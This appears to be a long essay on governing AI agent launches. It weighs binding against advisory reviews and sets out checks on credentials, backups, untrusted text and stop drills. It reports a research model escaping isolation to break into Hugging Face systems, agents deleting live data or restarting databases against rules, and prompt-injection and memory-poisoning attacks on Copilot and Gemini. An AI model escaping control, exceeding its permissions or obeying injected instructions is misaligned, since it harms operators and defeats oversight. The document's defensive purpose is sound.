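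Any review that can stop a launch also has to be tolerable enough that teams use it. Google found that engineers are likely to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially close to a deadline. Quietly launching an agent on an employee's own credentials is probably worse than launching it after a weak review.

### Amazon's "controlled friction"

Amazon reportedly tightened approvals after two expensive failures of its retail site. On March 2, 2026, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. On March 5, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which summarizes press accounts of internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders for the first failure and 6.3 million for the second.

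According to the same accounts, Amazon began a 90-day reset covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. To change one of these systems, engineers had to get extra approvals, document the change and follow automated reliability checks. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, described the aim as "controlled friction".

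AI's role is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting and reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents and that the second omitted the reference. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's further report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

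Amazon's denial and the reported reset can both be true, because a rule requiring extra approval for every change to 335 critical systems isn't specific to engineers who use AI. The reported rule on senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless Amazon considered such a rule and dropped it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the senior reviews as fact, and recommends that other companies require senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. In a company where AI helps with most changes, that could mean reviewing a very large share of them. Sorting changes by the importance of the system, as Amazon reportedly did, is more practical and avoids arguments about how much of a change came from an AI tool.

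The outages are weaker evidence for blocking reviews than the response to them might suggest. In the one case that involved AI, the tool had no direct effect on the live system; a person acted on its bad advice. A second reviewer who consulted the same wiki might have done the same. Amazon concluded that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, which is an argument for limits inside the systems. Reviews also require staff, and Roytburg notes that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, which probably made reviewers harder to find.

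### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides work on a model into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment (release to customers). Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

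OpenAI's step from research to staff use is the one most like giving an agent tool access. During research the model runs in an isolated environment, but once employees use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before that step, it tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before release, it runs more evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use. Each stage produces evidence for the next decision. A company could do something similar by giving an agent read access first, then write access to a copy of the database, and finally write access to the live one.

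OpenAI tightened these requirements after a serious failure. In July 2026, a research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI concedes that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the DNS incident in September, it again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

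Those delays suggest that a company can make binding internal decisions even under heavy competitive pressure. But the pauses followed incidents and new evidence of dangerous capabilities, so they don't show that a routine stage review has ever blocked a model.

It also matters who can say no. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Similarly, the advisory group may check decisions made in the new stage reviews, under the committee's supervision. The reviews can bind the team that built the model, but under the 2025 framework the final decision belongs to executives who also have reasons to want the launch, a pressure much like the one Morton Thiokol's managers faced.

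OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. In an advisory review, the reviewer has to persuade the team that something is wrong. A safety case moves the burden of proof to the team, which has to persuade the reviewer that the system is safe and can't launch without evidence. For agents, this may matter more than the veto itself. A reviewer might never have thought to ask about a token in an unrelated file at PocketOS, but a requirement to show what every reachable credential could do might have exposed it.

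### Which launches need a binding decision

The obvious objection is delay, and Google's experience shows that it is a serious one. But a company doesn't need a gate in front of every agent. The premises of the argument can be turned into a test, under which a launch needs a binding decision from outside the team only if all of these are true:

- The agent could harm people outside the launching team, such as customers or another team that uses the same database.
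- Nobody could reverse the harm in time, using a recovery method that the company has actually tried.
- No limit outside the model would stop or hold the action before the loss passed an amount the company has agreed to accept.

Otherwise the team decides for itself, with a short checklist and whatever advice it wants. Some hypothetical launches show how the test would work:

| What the agent can do | Who decides |
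|---|---|
| Draft replies that an employee reads and sends | The team |
| Edit code in a separate copy, with no live credentials and no power to deploy | The team |
| Pay refunds up to $50 each and $1,000 a day, with both caps enforced by the payment system | The team, if the company accepts that loss |
| Pay refunds with caps written only in the agent's instructions | Outside reviewers |
| Read customer records and send email to any address | Outside reviewers |
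| Delete live customer data and its backups | Outside reviewers |

Two of the refund and email cases use ordinary technology, and a small team could build either in an afternoon, so a rule based on size or novelty might let them take the short path. An elaborate new coding agent would not have to wait for anyone's approval if it had no access to live systems.

The weak point is that the launching team supplies the answers. Crane would have put his agent on the short path in good faith. The team should therefore have to back its answers with evidence: a list of what each credential allows, a record showing that a forbidden action failed when someone tried it, and a timed restore from backup. Software could check much of this evidence, as Google's self-service tool did for launches. If the evidence is missing, the launch should go to the reviewers.

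A new write tool or a broader credential should trigger the test again, even if the agent hasn't changed. The rule also has to cover changes people make through an agent. AWS reportedly didn't apply its two-person approval to engineers using Kiro.

A company with 20 agent launches a week would need ten reviewers to examine them all if each worked at the pace of Google's launch engineer. If only a fifth of the launches met the test for review, it would need two. Agent reviews may well take longer than Google's because the reviewer has to run the same task many times, but the number of reviewers needed would still fall by four-fifths.

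Even a short list of binding reviews can create a long queue, as it did for Google's production readiness reviews (PRRs). Reviewers should have a deadline, perhaps five working days, after which the decision passes to a named executive who can approve the launch but must sign for it. Automatic approval at the deadline would be simpler, but launches would then go ahead without anyone approving them whenever the reviewers were busiest.

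## The case for advisory reviews and built-in limits

Delay is the most visible drawback of a gate, but critics' more basic objection is that people outside a team are badly placed to judge its system, and that giving them a veto makes it harder for them to learn about it. A team that could lose its launch date over one answer has a reason to describe its agent in the most reassuring terms. It may also avoid the review altogether, since Google found that engineers tend to sidestep a process they consider burdensome. A team risks much less by admitting a weakness in an advisory review.

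The second part of the position, built-in limits, relies less on anyone's judgment. If the payment system blocks any refund above $50, nobody has to predict whether the agent will try to issue a larger one.

### AWS's self-run review

AWS designed its operational readiness review (ORR) to stop known causes of incidents from recurring "without slowing builders down", according to AWS's *The ORR mechanism*. A review starts when somebody proposes a new service, a new feature or a change of architecture. The team answers the design questions first but can already see the later ones, so it knows while the design is still easy to change that it will have to explain how to roll back a release. It answers the development and testing questions partway through and finishes with a plan for reducing the remaining risks. AWS keeps separate checklists for different occasions, such as a new public service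 or a minor feature, and advises customers to avoid questions that teams will answer with "not applicable".

One sample question from AWS is "Do any of your hosts pin certificates?" A program that pins a certificate connects only to a server that presents that exact digital ID, so it stops working if somebody replaces it. Answering yes marks a high risk. The guidance beside the question recommends against pinning and, for teams that have to do it, recommends pinning to the authority that issues certificates instead of to a single certificate. The engineer filling in the form learns the risk and the safer design together, and can start on a fix without waiting for a reviewer.

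The ORR is stricter than "advisory" suggests. Its questions cover only risks that would block a general launch, so some answers mean a service isn't ready, whoever fills in the form. The main difference from a gate is that the team judges its own readiness, which works only if it knows the true answers and is willing to act on them. For example, a self-run review gives little protection if the team wrongly believes its agent's token can only change domain names.

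### What DORA found about outside approval

The main statistical evidence against gates comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that surveys people who build and run software and became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DORA reported its findings on approval in *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). By then, its research covered six years and more than 31,000 professionals (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019, abstract).

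DORA examined organizations that required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes before release. It sorted respondents into four performance groups based on how often they deployed software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their deployments failed. Respondents with this formal approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. Formal approval is usually meant to reduce failed deployments, but DORA found no evidence that it was associated with a lower share of them.

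DORA's explanation is that approvals slow releases, so teams release their changes in larger batches, which do more damage when something goes wrong. DORA reports that its data supported this. But clear procedures seemed to help. Respondents who knew the steps to approval and expected to complete them promptly were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

According to one sentence in the report, earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that heavyweight approval was associated with lower failure rates, but the sentence is probably a slip because the rest of the passage contradicts it.

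The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against gates than it appears, because two of the four measures are about speed. Waiting for a committee makes changes take longer, so a gate pushes an organization toward the lowest group almost by definition. People who want gates already know that gates are slow. The result on failures is a more serious challenge to their position, but it can't show that gates are useless.

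DORA surveyed companies at a single point in time, so it can't tell whether the approvals came before or after the failures. DORA notes in its report that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. Suppose companies where 40% of deployments fail set up approval boards and reduce the rate to 20%, while companies that never had a board were at 20% all along. A survey taken afterward would find no difference between the two groups, even though the boards had halved the failure rate.

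The measure of failure was also coarse. DORA recorded failure rates in six bands, the best of which ran from 0% to 15%, so if a board cut failures from 12% to 3%, the data would not have shown it. The failure rate counts every failed deployment equally, whether it breaks a button or wipes a customer database. A gate meant to catch rare disasters could therefore succeed while barely changing the rate.

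DORA's evidence also has smaller problems. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably consists of organizations that already knew about the practices DORA prefers. The link between change approvals and delivery performance was significant only at p < 0.05, while most links in DORA's model were significant at p < 0.001. Still, if outside approval prevented a large share of failures wherever companies used it, the data would probably show some sign of that.

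Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports no correlation between sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, and better availability, business results or failure rates. But effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability, and Forrester argues that DORA's work compares centralized with decentralized approval and doesn't test whether companies need a process at all. The *2020 State of DevOps Report* by Puppet and CircleCI, which both sell automation tools, found the most effective change management at firms with a lot of automated testing and much less manual approval. "Effective" is an unreliable measure, though, because people whose systems stay up will tend to think well of their procedures.

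### Routine changes and a first grant of access

The 2019 DORA report specifically discusses significant changes, so its result isn't easy to set aside for a decision as unusual as giving an agent write access. Forrester describes the result more narrowly, as applying to organizations that send all their changes to a board. There are better reasons than that description for treating a first grant of access differently.

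DORA's explanation depends on changes piling up. Programmers keep working while the board deliberates, so the eventual release gets bigger and riskier. A team waiting for permission to let its agent pay refunds isn't building up a similar backlog, and it can keep testing the agent with read access in the meantime. A company also makes this decision much less often than it releases software, so it can spend longer on it.

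But a slow gate can lead teams to request more access than they need. If every approval takes three weeks, a sensible team will ask for permission to delete records now in case its agent needs it later. Agents could then end up with more access than they would have had without a gate.

Once an agent has its tools, most changes are routine, such as rewording an instruction or adding an example, perhaps several times a week. DORA's advice suits these changes well. It currently recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with support from automated tests and monitoring, and warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. DORA also advises against using one process for every change. It recommends extra scrutiny for risky changes and keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed to market against business risk. Whether to let an agent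 write to live customer records is plausibly one of those decisions.

### More changes than people can approve

AI has strengthened the argument about queues. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July of that year. AI use was associated with higher throughput, reversing the previous year's result, but also with more instability. DORA measures instability by how many deployments need immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident. The survey covered people using AI to build software, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that act on live systems.

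Both sides can use these results. More instability is a reason to check more carefully, but higher throughput leaves less time to check each change. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that after AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify merged each month, the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things. A committee approving every change would have had to double its hours or spend half as long on each one.

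DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to making the business case for AI, written with a Google Cloud team that helps companies adopt it, so it offers advice more than new evidence. It recommends using a company's internal software platform to provide guardrails for agents, and moving from manual checkpoints to automated, "nonoptional" security and quality gates. DORA evidently still wants bad changes to be stopped, but by these gates rather than by a committee.

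### Replacing inspection with enforcement

Google had moved in this direction years earlier with its shared frameworks, only partly because it had too few reviewers. Each service also had its own way of doing the same things, so engineers kept rebuilding features such as logging to meet the reviewers' standards. The same kinds of outage recurred in different services, and Google had no easy way to apply one team's fix to the others.

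The frameworks, written for Java, C++ and Go, dealt with both problems. Automated tests check that a service follows its framework's conventions, and when SREs improve a module, every service that uses it benefits, including the many without SRE support. Google reports that an idea can reach full production quality in days.

Limits built into a shared tool protect every agent that uses it. Once Railway's API delayed every deletion, the delay protected all its customers' agents, including those whose owners didn't know about readiness reviews.

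Google, however, kept its original review alongside the frameworks. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has followed the same model with an internal platform called Runway. According to GitLab's *Production Readiness Review*, services that use Runway automatically meet most of the company's readiness criteria, but their owners still have to open a review and work through a checklist.

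Frameworks also address only part of the problem. At Google, SREs can look after the shared platform while developers deal with bugs in the application's logic. With an agent, much of the danger is in that logic. For example, a payment tool can cap a refund at $50 but can't determine whether the customer was entitled to one.

Some limits can be very simple. DORA gives the example of a check that rejects any change that would raise computing or storage costs past a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Narrow credentials can limit access to data in the same way. EDB (2026), a company that sells Postgres database software, describes a design that gives each agent session a short-lived role suited to its purpose. The role determines which tables, columns and rows the agent can use, and the database enforces it exactly as it would for a human analyst. An instruction hidden in an email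 can still lead the model to request data outside its role, but the database will block the request.

The design still depends on who declares the purpose, since an agent that could choose its own purpose might choose one with more access. A database role also limits only actions that go through the database. According to published accounts, the PocketOS agent used the hosting provider's API to delete the storage underneath the database, which no database role would have prevented.

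A staged rollout widens access in steps, with a check at each step and a way to reverse it, and adds evidence from real use. Google's SREs sometimes help teams run a "dark launch", in which a new service receives a copy of some live traffic but users never see its responses. An agent could work on real refund requests while the company records what it would have paid and compares that with what employees decided. This tests single decisions better than long tasks, because the agent never sees the results of actions it didn't take. The company can then let the agent pay a few real refunds, and more if those go well.

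Small stages usually miss rare faults, though. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 2,000 refunds, a trial of 100 refunds has about a 5% chance of revealing it. The company would need about 6,000 refunds for a 95% chance. A staged rollout therefore also needs a cap, so that the company can afford the first serious mistake whenever it happens.

### PostgresAI's test on live databases

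PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 23, 2026) describes a test of enforcement on databases. Nikolay Samokhvalov, the company's CEO, reports how recent models managed live Postgres databases, each with a primary server and a standby, under simultaneous traffic. The models could write valid commands, but valid commands can still cause outages. For example, a change to a table may have to wait for a slow report to finish, and every later query on that table then waits behind the change.

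Acting alone, the models broke live databases 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, yet in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database. Three of those attempts broke the live primary server. The other two stopped in rehearsal only because they tripped a threshold the model had set itself.

PostgresAI's alternative splits the work between an Analyst, an Auditor and an Actor:

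- The Analyst is a model that investigates a problem and drafts a change, but can't write to the live database.
- The Auditor is a separate model that reads the draft along with measurements from a trial on a cloned database. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back.
- The Actor is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It rehearses each step on the clone, applies only approved steps, and is the only component that can write to the live database.

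When PostgresAI replayed the models' changes through this arrangement, the trials and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a company that sells database tools and consulting. PostgresAI acknowledges that the replay was retrospective and in-sample, so it did not test the design on fresh cases. Thirteen harmful changes is also a small sample, and at least three seem to come from one model repeating one task. The 378 included changes that PostgresAI had not classified as safe or harmful, so some approvals may have been mistakes.

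The failures of individual checks are more informative than the total. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because they looked unused on the primary server. This crippled a second server that relied on them, and checks that covered only the primary server missed the problem. As an auditor, GLM-5.3 approved a change that would lock a table dangerously, because the trial had run quickly on a compact copy. Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything. A company using this arrangement would need to test its auditing model and its database copies as carefully as it tests the agent.

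PostgresAI's design still requires binding approval for every change before it reaches the live database. The process is fast enough for each change to be reviewed as it comes, with evidence from a trial of that exact change. In a launch review, by contrast, reviewers have to approve months of future actions at once, before anyone knows what they will be.

### Checking the limits themselves

All these protections depend on being set up correctly, which is the main difficulty for this position. In PostgresAI's design, the Actor protects the database only if nothing else can change it. An Analyst that found an administrator's password in a stray file could bypass both the Auditor and the Actor, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.

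Programmers can also leave an available limit unused. *What a policy gate catches in AI-generated code and what slips through*, a blog post, describes a small test in which four AI coding setups each wrote an agent for managing files. They used a toolkit from LangChain, which makes components for building agents. The toolkit can confine an agent to one folder and a short list of operations, but if the programmer leaves those settings out, the agent can use the whole file system and every operation, including deletion. Three of the setups applied the limits, but the fourth, Claude Code, did not. Four attempts are too few to show how common the mistake is, and the blogger doesn't claim otherwise.

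An automated policy check caught that omission, so supporters of built-in limits can reasonably reply that software can do much of the verifying too, and that its checks don't get worse with repetition. A company could refuse to deploy any agent whose settings leave the folder blank. It could also run a script that uses the agent's own credentials to try to delete a dummy record, and block the launch if the deletion succeeds. This works well for limits that somebody has thought of, but less well for a credential that nobody remembers, because a person has to decide what the script should check and whether it covers every route to the data.

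Even where reviewers have already approved a shared set of tools, someone has to confirm for each launch that the agent has no access beyond those tools and that the company could bear the worst damage they could do. That person should not belong to the launching team, because the check has to find the team's own mistaken beliefs about access. If the team can show that both conditions are met, it needs only advice. If it can't, nobody yet knows whether the limits will hold, and the argument for letting the team decide alone no longer applies.

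## What to check before an agent gets its tools

Reviewers need to know what to ask to confirm an agent's limits before launch. *Appendix A* of AWS's operational readiness review guidance shows step by step how to turn an incident into a review question, using an example that doesn't involve AI.

A team described its infrastructure in a template, a file that AWS's CloudFormation tool uses to configure the live system. During an approved change, someone gave a program two extra database permissions by hand and didn't add them to the template. The program ran without trouble for months, until the team updated the template for an unrelated feature. CloudFormation then replaced the live permissions with those in the file, and the program's database searches began to fail. Going back to the last working template didn't help, because it lacked the permissions too. Testing had missed the problem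 because the test environment gave the program every permission, which spared testers from permission errors.

AWS's question for future reviews covers more than the fault, because teams have to explain how they avoid harming customers whenever they manage resources with CloudFormation. AWS advises them to preview an update's changes, look for settings changed by hand, and test in an environment that mirrors the live one. It also recommends including a link to the postmortem so that engineers can see why the question is there.

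The same method works for the Replit incident, in which an agent changed a database during a freeze and the live app shared that database with testing. It is more useful to ask what would happen to live data if the agent ran its most destructive command during a test or a freeze than to ask whether it can run the command that caused the loss. The guidance could be to give testing its own database and credentials, and to enforce a freeze by removing write permission. Reviewers could then ask whether anyone has tried a rollback without relying on the agent's advice.

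The questions a reviewer asks depend on how they explain the Replit incident, in which an AI agent wrote to a production database. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, released one for AI agents in December 2025. Its launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives Replit as the example of a "rogue agent". *Production Checklist for Tool-Using AI Agents in Enterprise Apps* (Malandrino, 2026) instead attributes the incident to a missing production gate, because the agent should never have been able to write to that database. The first explanation leads to questions about spotting strange behavior, and the second to questions about access, which a reviewer can settle before launch.

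The Replit incident fits OWASP's definition of "tool misuse" better than its definition of a "rogue agent." Tool misuse covers an agent that stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, for example by deleting valuable data. A rogue agent is malicious or compromised, and nobody has shown that Replit's was either. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author sat on the OWASP list's review board, quotes both definitions.

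### What a list of past failures leaves out

Surfing Complexity's blog post *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* objects to AWS's name for its postmortems and to the idea behind it. The blogger argues that live software always contains many undiscovered defects yet works most of the time, so a defect alone can't explain an incident. The explanation also has to include how the defect combined with everything else, and a team looking for errors may miss that. Correcting an error usually means adding a constraint, and people may then find dangerous ways around it.

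AWS's own example supports the objection. The test environment had unlimited permissions to get around permission errors, and those permissions hid the fault. PocketOS also lost its data through a combination of problems that a company could tolerate individually for years, namely a stored token, an API that deleted data without requiring confirmation, and a credential mismatch in staging.

In its guidance on the ORR tool, AWS suggests that companies also write questions based on near misses and on failures they fear but haven't had. For example, if an agent tried to delete a live table and failed only because it misspelled the table's name, that near miss would justify a question. But people will still miss some combinations because they can't imagine every failure in advance.

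Reviewers can cover more risks by wording their questions carefully. Asking "What could the agent delete with every credential it can find?" covers more than asking "Does the agent handle login errors properly?", which addresses one way a deletion could happen. The broader question includes ways nobody has thought of, because its answer doesn't depend on why the agent would delete something.

Zhong and colleagues found many users who had switched off approval prompts because there were too many, which is the kind of workaround the blogger warned about. A reviewer who wants to add a prompt should therefore first estimate how often people will see it.

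### Nine checks

The checks below come from the incidents and from published guidance. If a check fails, the team should not grant the access it covers, but could still launch the agent with less access.

| Subject | Question | Evidence | Finding that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | What could the agent do with every tool it has and every credential it could find? | A search of everything the agent can read, and a trial of what each key allows | A key that reaches beyond the task, or one whose powers nobody can state |
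| Test and live systems | Can the agent's work in testing change live data? | A destructive command in the test copy, with a comparison of live data before and after | Shared storage, or a live credential within reach of the test |
| Irreversible actions | Which actions can nobody undo, and who approves them? | One trial in which the approver refuses and one in which nobody answers | The action goes ahead in either trial |
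| Backups | Could the company recover if the agent deleted everything within its reach? | A timed restore, and an attempt to delete the backup with the agent's credentials | The restore fails or takes too long, or the deletion works |
| Untrusted text | What could a stranger get the agent to do? | Planted instructions in every kind of text the agent reads | A forbidden action takes effect |
| Spending and rates | How much can the agent spend or change in an hour or a day? | A deliberate loop that runs until something stops it | No limit on the total, or a limit the agent can change |
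| Logs | Can someone work out what the agent did without asking it? | A colleague's reconstruction of a test run from the logs and database | Missing actions, or logs the agent can alter |
| Stop | How much can the agent still do after someone decides to stop it? | A timed drill while the agent is busy | Actions continue past the agreed time |
| Response | Who deals with a failure at any hour when the agent is running? | An unannounced practice alert | Nobody with the necessary access answers in time |

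### Finding out what the agent can reach

The team should base its search for credentials on what the agent can read, because the team's own list may leave out a key like the one at PocketOS. The team can run ordinary secret-scanning software under the agent's account, across every file, setting and saved conversation the agent can open. The team should then try each key on dummy data.

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends short-lived credentials, which make a forgotten key less dangerous. It also describes how excess permissions build up. An agent gets an "access denied" error, an engineer adds the missing permission, and nobody asks whether the agent should have attempted that action. Each addition looks reasonable, so people who review them one at a time don't notice how much access the agent has gained. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the access errors from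 testing and how the team dealt with them.

The list of an agent's tools should specify which actions the agent may take with each one, because an entry like "can use the billing system" is too vague. Malandrino gives an example in which an agent may read an invoice's status and pay refunds under €50 automatically, but larger refunds need human review and bulk data exports are blocked. Malandrino also cites a test of Progent, a system that enforces such rules on individual tool calls. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 7.3%, and to zero with hand-written rules. The test used a published set of attacks, so an attacker who studied a company's rules might succeed more often.

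The test system has to resemble the live one without sharing anything with it. In AWS's example, permissions were looser in testing, which hid the fault. An agent's test account should therefore have the same permissions as its live account, but with separate data and keys. The most direct way to prove the systems are separate is to try every test credential on a dummy record in the live system, which should reject each one.

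Untrusted text is dangerous mainly when the agent reading it also has other access. AWS advises against letting any one component read sensitive data, communicate with the outside world and also take in untrusted content. An agent that uses a customer database to answer customers' emails does all three. The team could split the job so that the component that reads incoming mail can't look up other customers, or it could limit replies to the address on file.

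In *Agentic Security* (2026), Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the agent sends earlier emails and attachments out of the company. Another attack planted text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and affected its answers weeks later. A test that ends with the conversation would miss that, so testers need to check again in a new session.

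This test should also cover tool descriptions, because the agent reads them when deciding what to call. Malandrino cites a study that found malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Malandrino recommends approving one exact version of each tool and having software check the version and its digital signature at every call.

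Under the standard AWS sets in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a single unauthorized tool call in the adversarial tests blocks the release. The rule in the table above is looser and blocks a release only if the forbidden action takes effect. If a gateway outside the model stops the call, the protection has worked even though the model was fooled. The team should still investigate, but requiring that the model never be fooled would probably reward teams for running easy tests.

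### Approvals, backups and limits

AWS sorts an agent's actions into three tiers in *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own, tells an operator about medium-risk ones as it proceeds, and waits for approval before taking any that are high-risk or irreversible. But in *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS suggests a stricter baseline, where even a low-risk write needs one person's approval.

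An agent that pays 2,000 small refunds a day would need 2,000 approvals a day under the stricter version. At a minute each, they would take more than 33 hours, a full working day for at least four people. AWS warns in the same guidance that sending everything to a reviewer produces rubber-stamping. The three-tier version is more practical, provided that enforced caps limit the size of the actions treated as small.

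Ordinary code should decide which tier an action belongs to, because a language model that reads the same hostile email as the agent might also accept the attacker's claim that the action is harmless. If nobody answers a request for approval, AWS's usual default is to block the action. AWS also allows standing approvals for routine operations, but only for a specific command or resource, since approving a whole type of action removes human oversight of it.

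Approvers need independent information as well as time. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which someone plants false information in an agent's memory. The agent then says it has verified the policy requirements for a fraudulent payment, and a finance employee approves the payment on that basis. The approval screen should show the invoice and the supplier's record directly from the systems that hold them, next to the agent's explanation.

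Even then, people miss things. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) reports an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, said that "humans are not terribly consistent". The team can therefore test the approvers too, by adding a few plainly wrong requests to the queue during a trial and counting how many they approve.

Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, already includes backup, restore and disaster recovery. With an agent, the company also has to keep the backup where none of the agent's credentials work. AWS's graduated-autonomy design records the state of the data before each action, which makes single mistakes easier to undo, but that record doesn't help against a mass deletion if the agent can delete the record too.

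Spending limits need the same separation. Malandrino argues that they should be enforced by ordinary software outside the agent, which the agent can't adjust or negotiate with. Before the deletion, Lemkin ran up $607 in extra charges in three and a half days on a $25-a-month Replit plan. An alert at $100 would have cost nothing and might have prompted someone to look at what the agent was doing.

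Writes should have tighter rate limits than reads, because an agent stuck in a loop of reads mostly wastes money, while a loop of writes damages data. In *Secure agent tool usage*, AWS says that companies often treat rate limits only as a way to control costs. A hijacked agent can then make many calls before anyone responds.

### Noticing a failure and stopping it

Malandrino recommends logging what the agent did, what information it had at the time and the reasoning it produced, all under a shared identifier so that an investigator can connect them. The reasoning can help the investigator, but it is the agent's own account, so the log of actions has to come from the tools or the gateway. Customers' messages may contain personal data, so the team needs to decide what to remove before storing them.

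Reviewers should test an agent's stop button in a drill because it may not stop everything. In AWS's graduated-autonomy design, an operator can activate a single rule that denies every tool call, typically within seconds. The rule blocks calls that pass through the gateway, but it doesn't recall emails already queued in another system, and an agent with a direct database password could keep using the database. During the drill, someone should count the actions that finish after the stop, including those in other systems.

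The company also has to get the work done while the agent is off. AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers the written instructions for this, which should include the steps for doing the job by hand, the access people will need and the conditions for switching the agent back on. Staff need to be able to open the instructions during an outage, so the company can't keep them in a wiki that depends on the failed system. AWS recommends talking through the procedure every quarter and carrying it out in a test environment twice a year.

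AWS also wants clear triggers, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that nobody loses time debating whether the situation is serious. That example would catch an agent that has broken down, but not one that is paying the wrong refunds, because those payments return no errors. A refund agent needs triggers based on business metrics, such as a daily total far above normal or a jump in refunds to new accounts.

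The people on call may also need help from someone outside engineering. Malandrino points out that an engineer can stop the agent but may not know whether a disputed refund was right, so the practice alert should also reach someone from customer service or finance.

### AWS's and OWASP's lists

AWS's Agentic AI Lens, the source of several practices above, is a guide for customers who build agents on AWS. Its *Appendix A* lists 89 practices under operations, security and reliability alone, and AWS rates 55 of them as high risk if omitted.

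AWS suggests starting with the high-risk practices, but a reviewer shouldn't block every launch that lacks one. In the appendix, AWS also gives a high rating to making answers start sooner, but only a medium one to regular permission audits. The ratings help a team decide what to build first. Unlike the ORR questions, they don't show when a launch becomes unsafe.

The lens covers most of the nine checks, usually in more detail. The clearest gap is backups of the data an agent can change, which none of the 89 titles mentions. Most of the titles about recovery concern the agent's own memory and workflows. AWS covers backups in its general cloud guidance, but a team working only from the lens's titles could miss them.

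AWS also describes five levels of maturity for tool security. At the lowest, an agent has blanket access and decides for itself which tools it may use. At the fourth, a gateway outside the agent blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it. A reviewer should check for this blocking before an agent can write to live data. AWS names its own products for this, but any gateway that blocks calls in the same way would work.

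The OWASP list is shorter and organized by threat:

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Nearest of the nine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a new aim | Untrusted text |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use | Irreversible actions, spending and rates |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | Tools and credentials |
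| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or model contains something malicious | Tools and credentials, untrusted text |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Tools and credentials, in part |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information stored today misleads the agent later | Untrusted text |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
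| Cascading failures | One agent's mistake spreads to others | Spending and rates, stop, in part |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | Irreversible actions |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it | Logs, stop |

A company that connects several agents needs a tenth check, on whether one agent can make another exceed its permissions. AWS's graduated-autonomy design sensibly gives a delegated action the permissions of the least trusted agent in the delegation chain.

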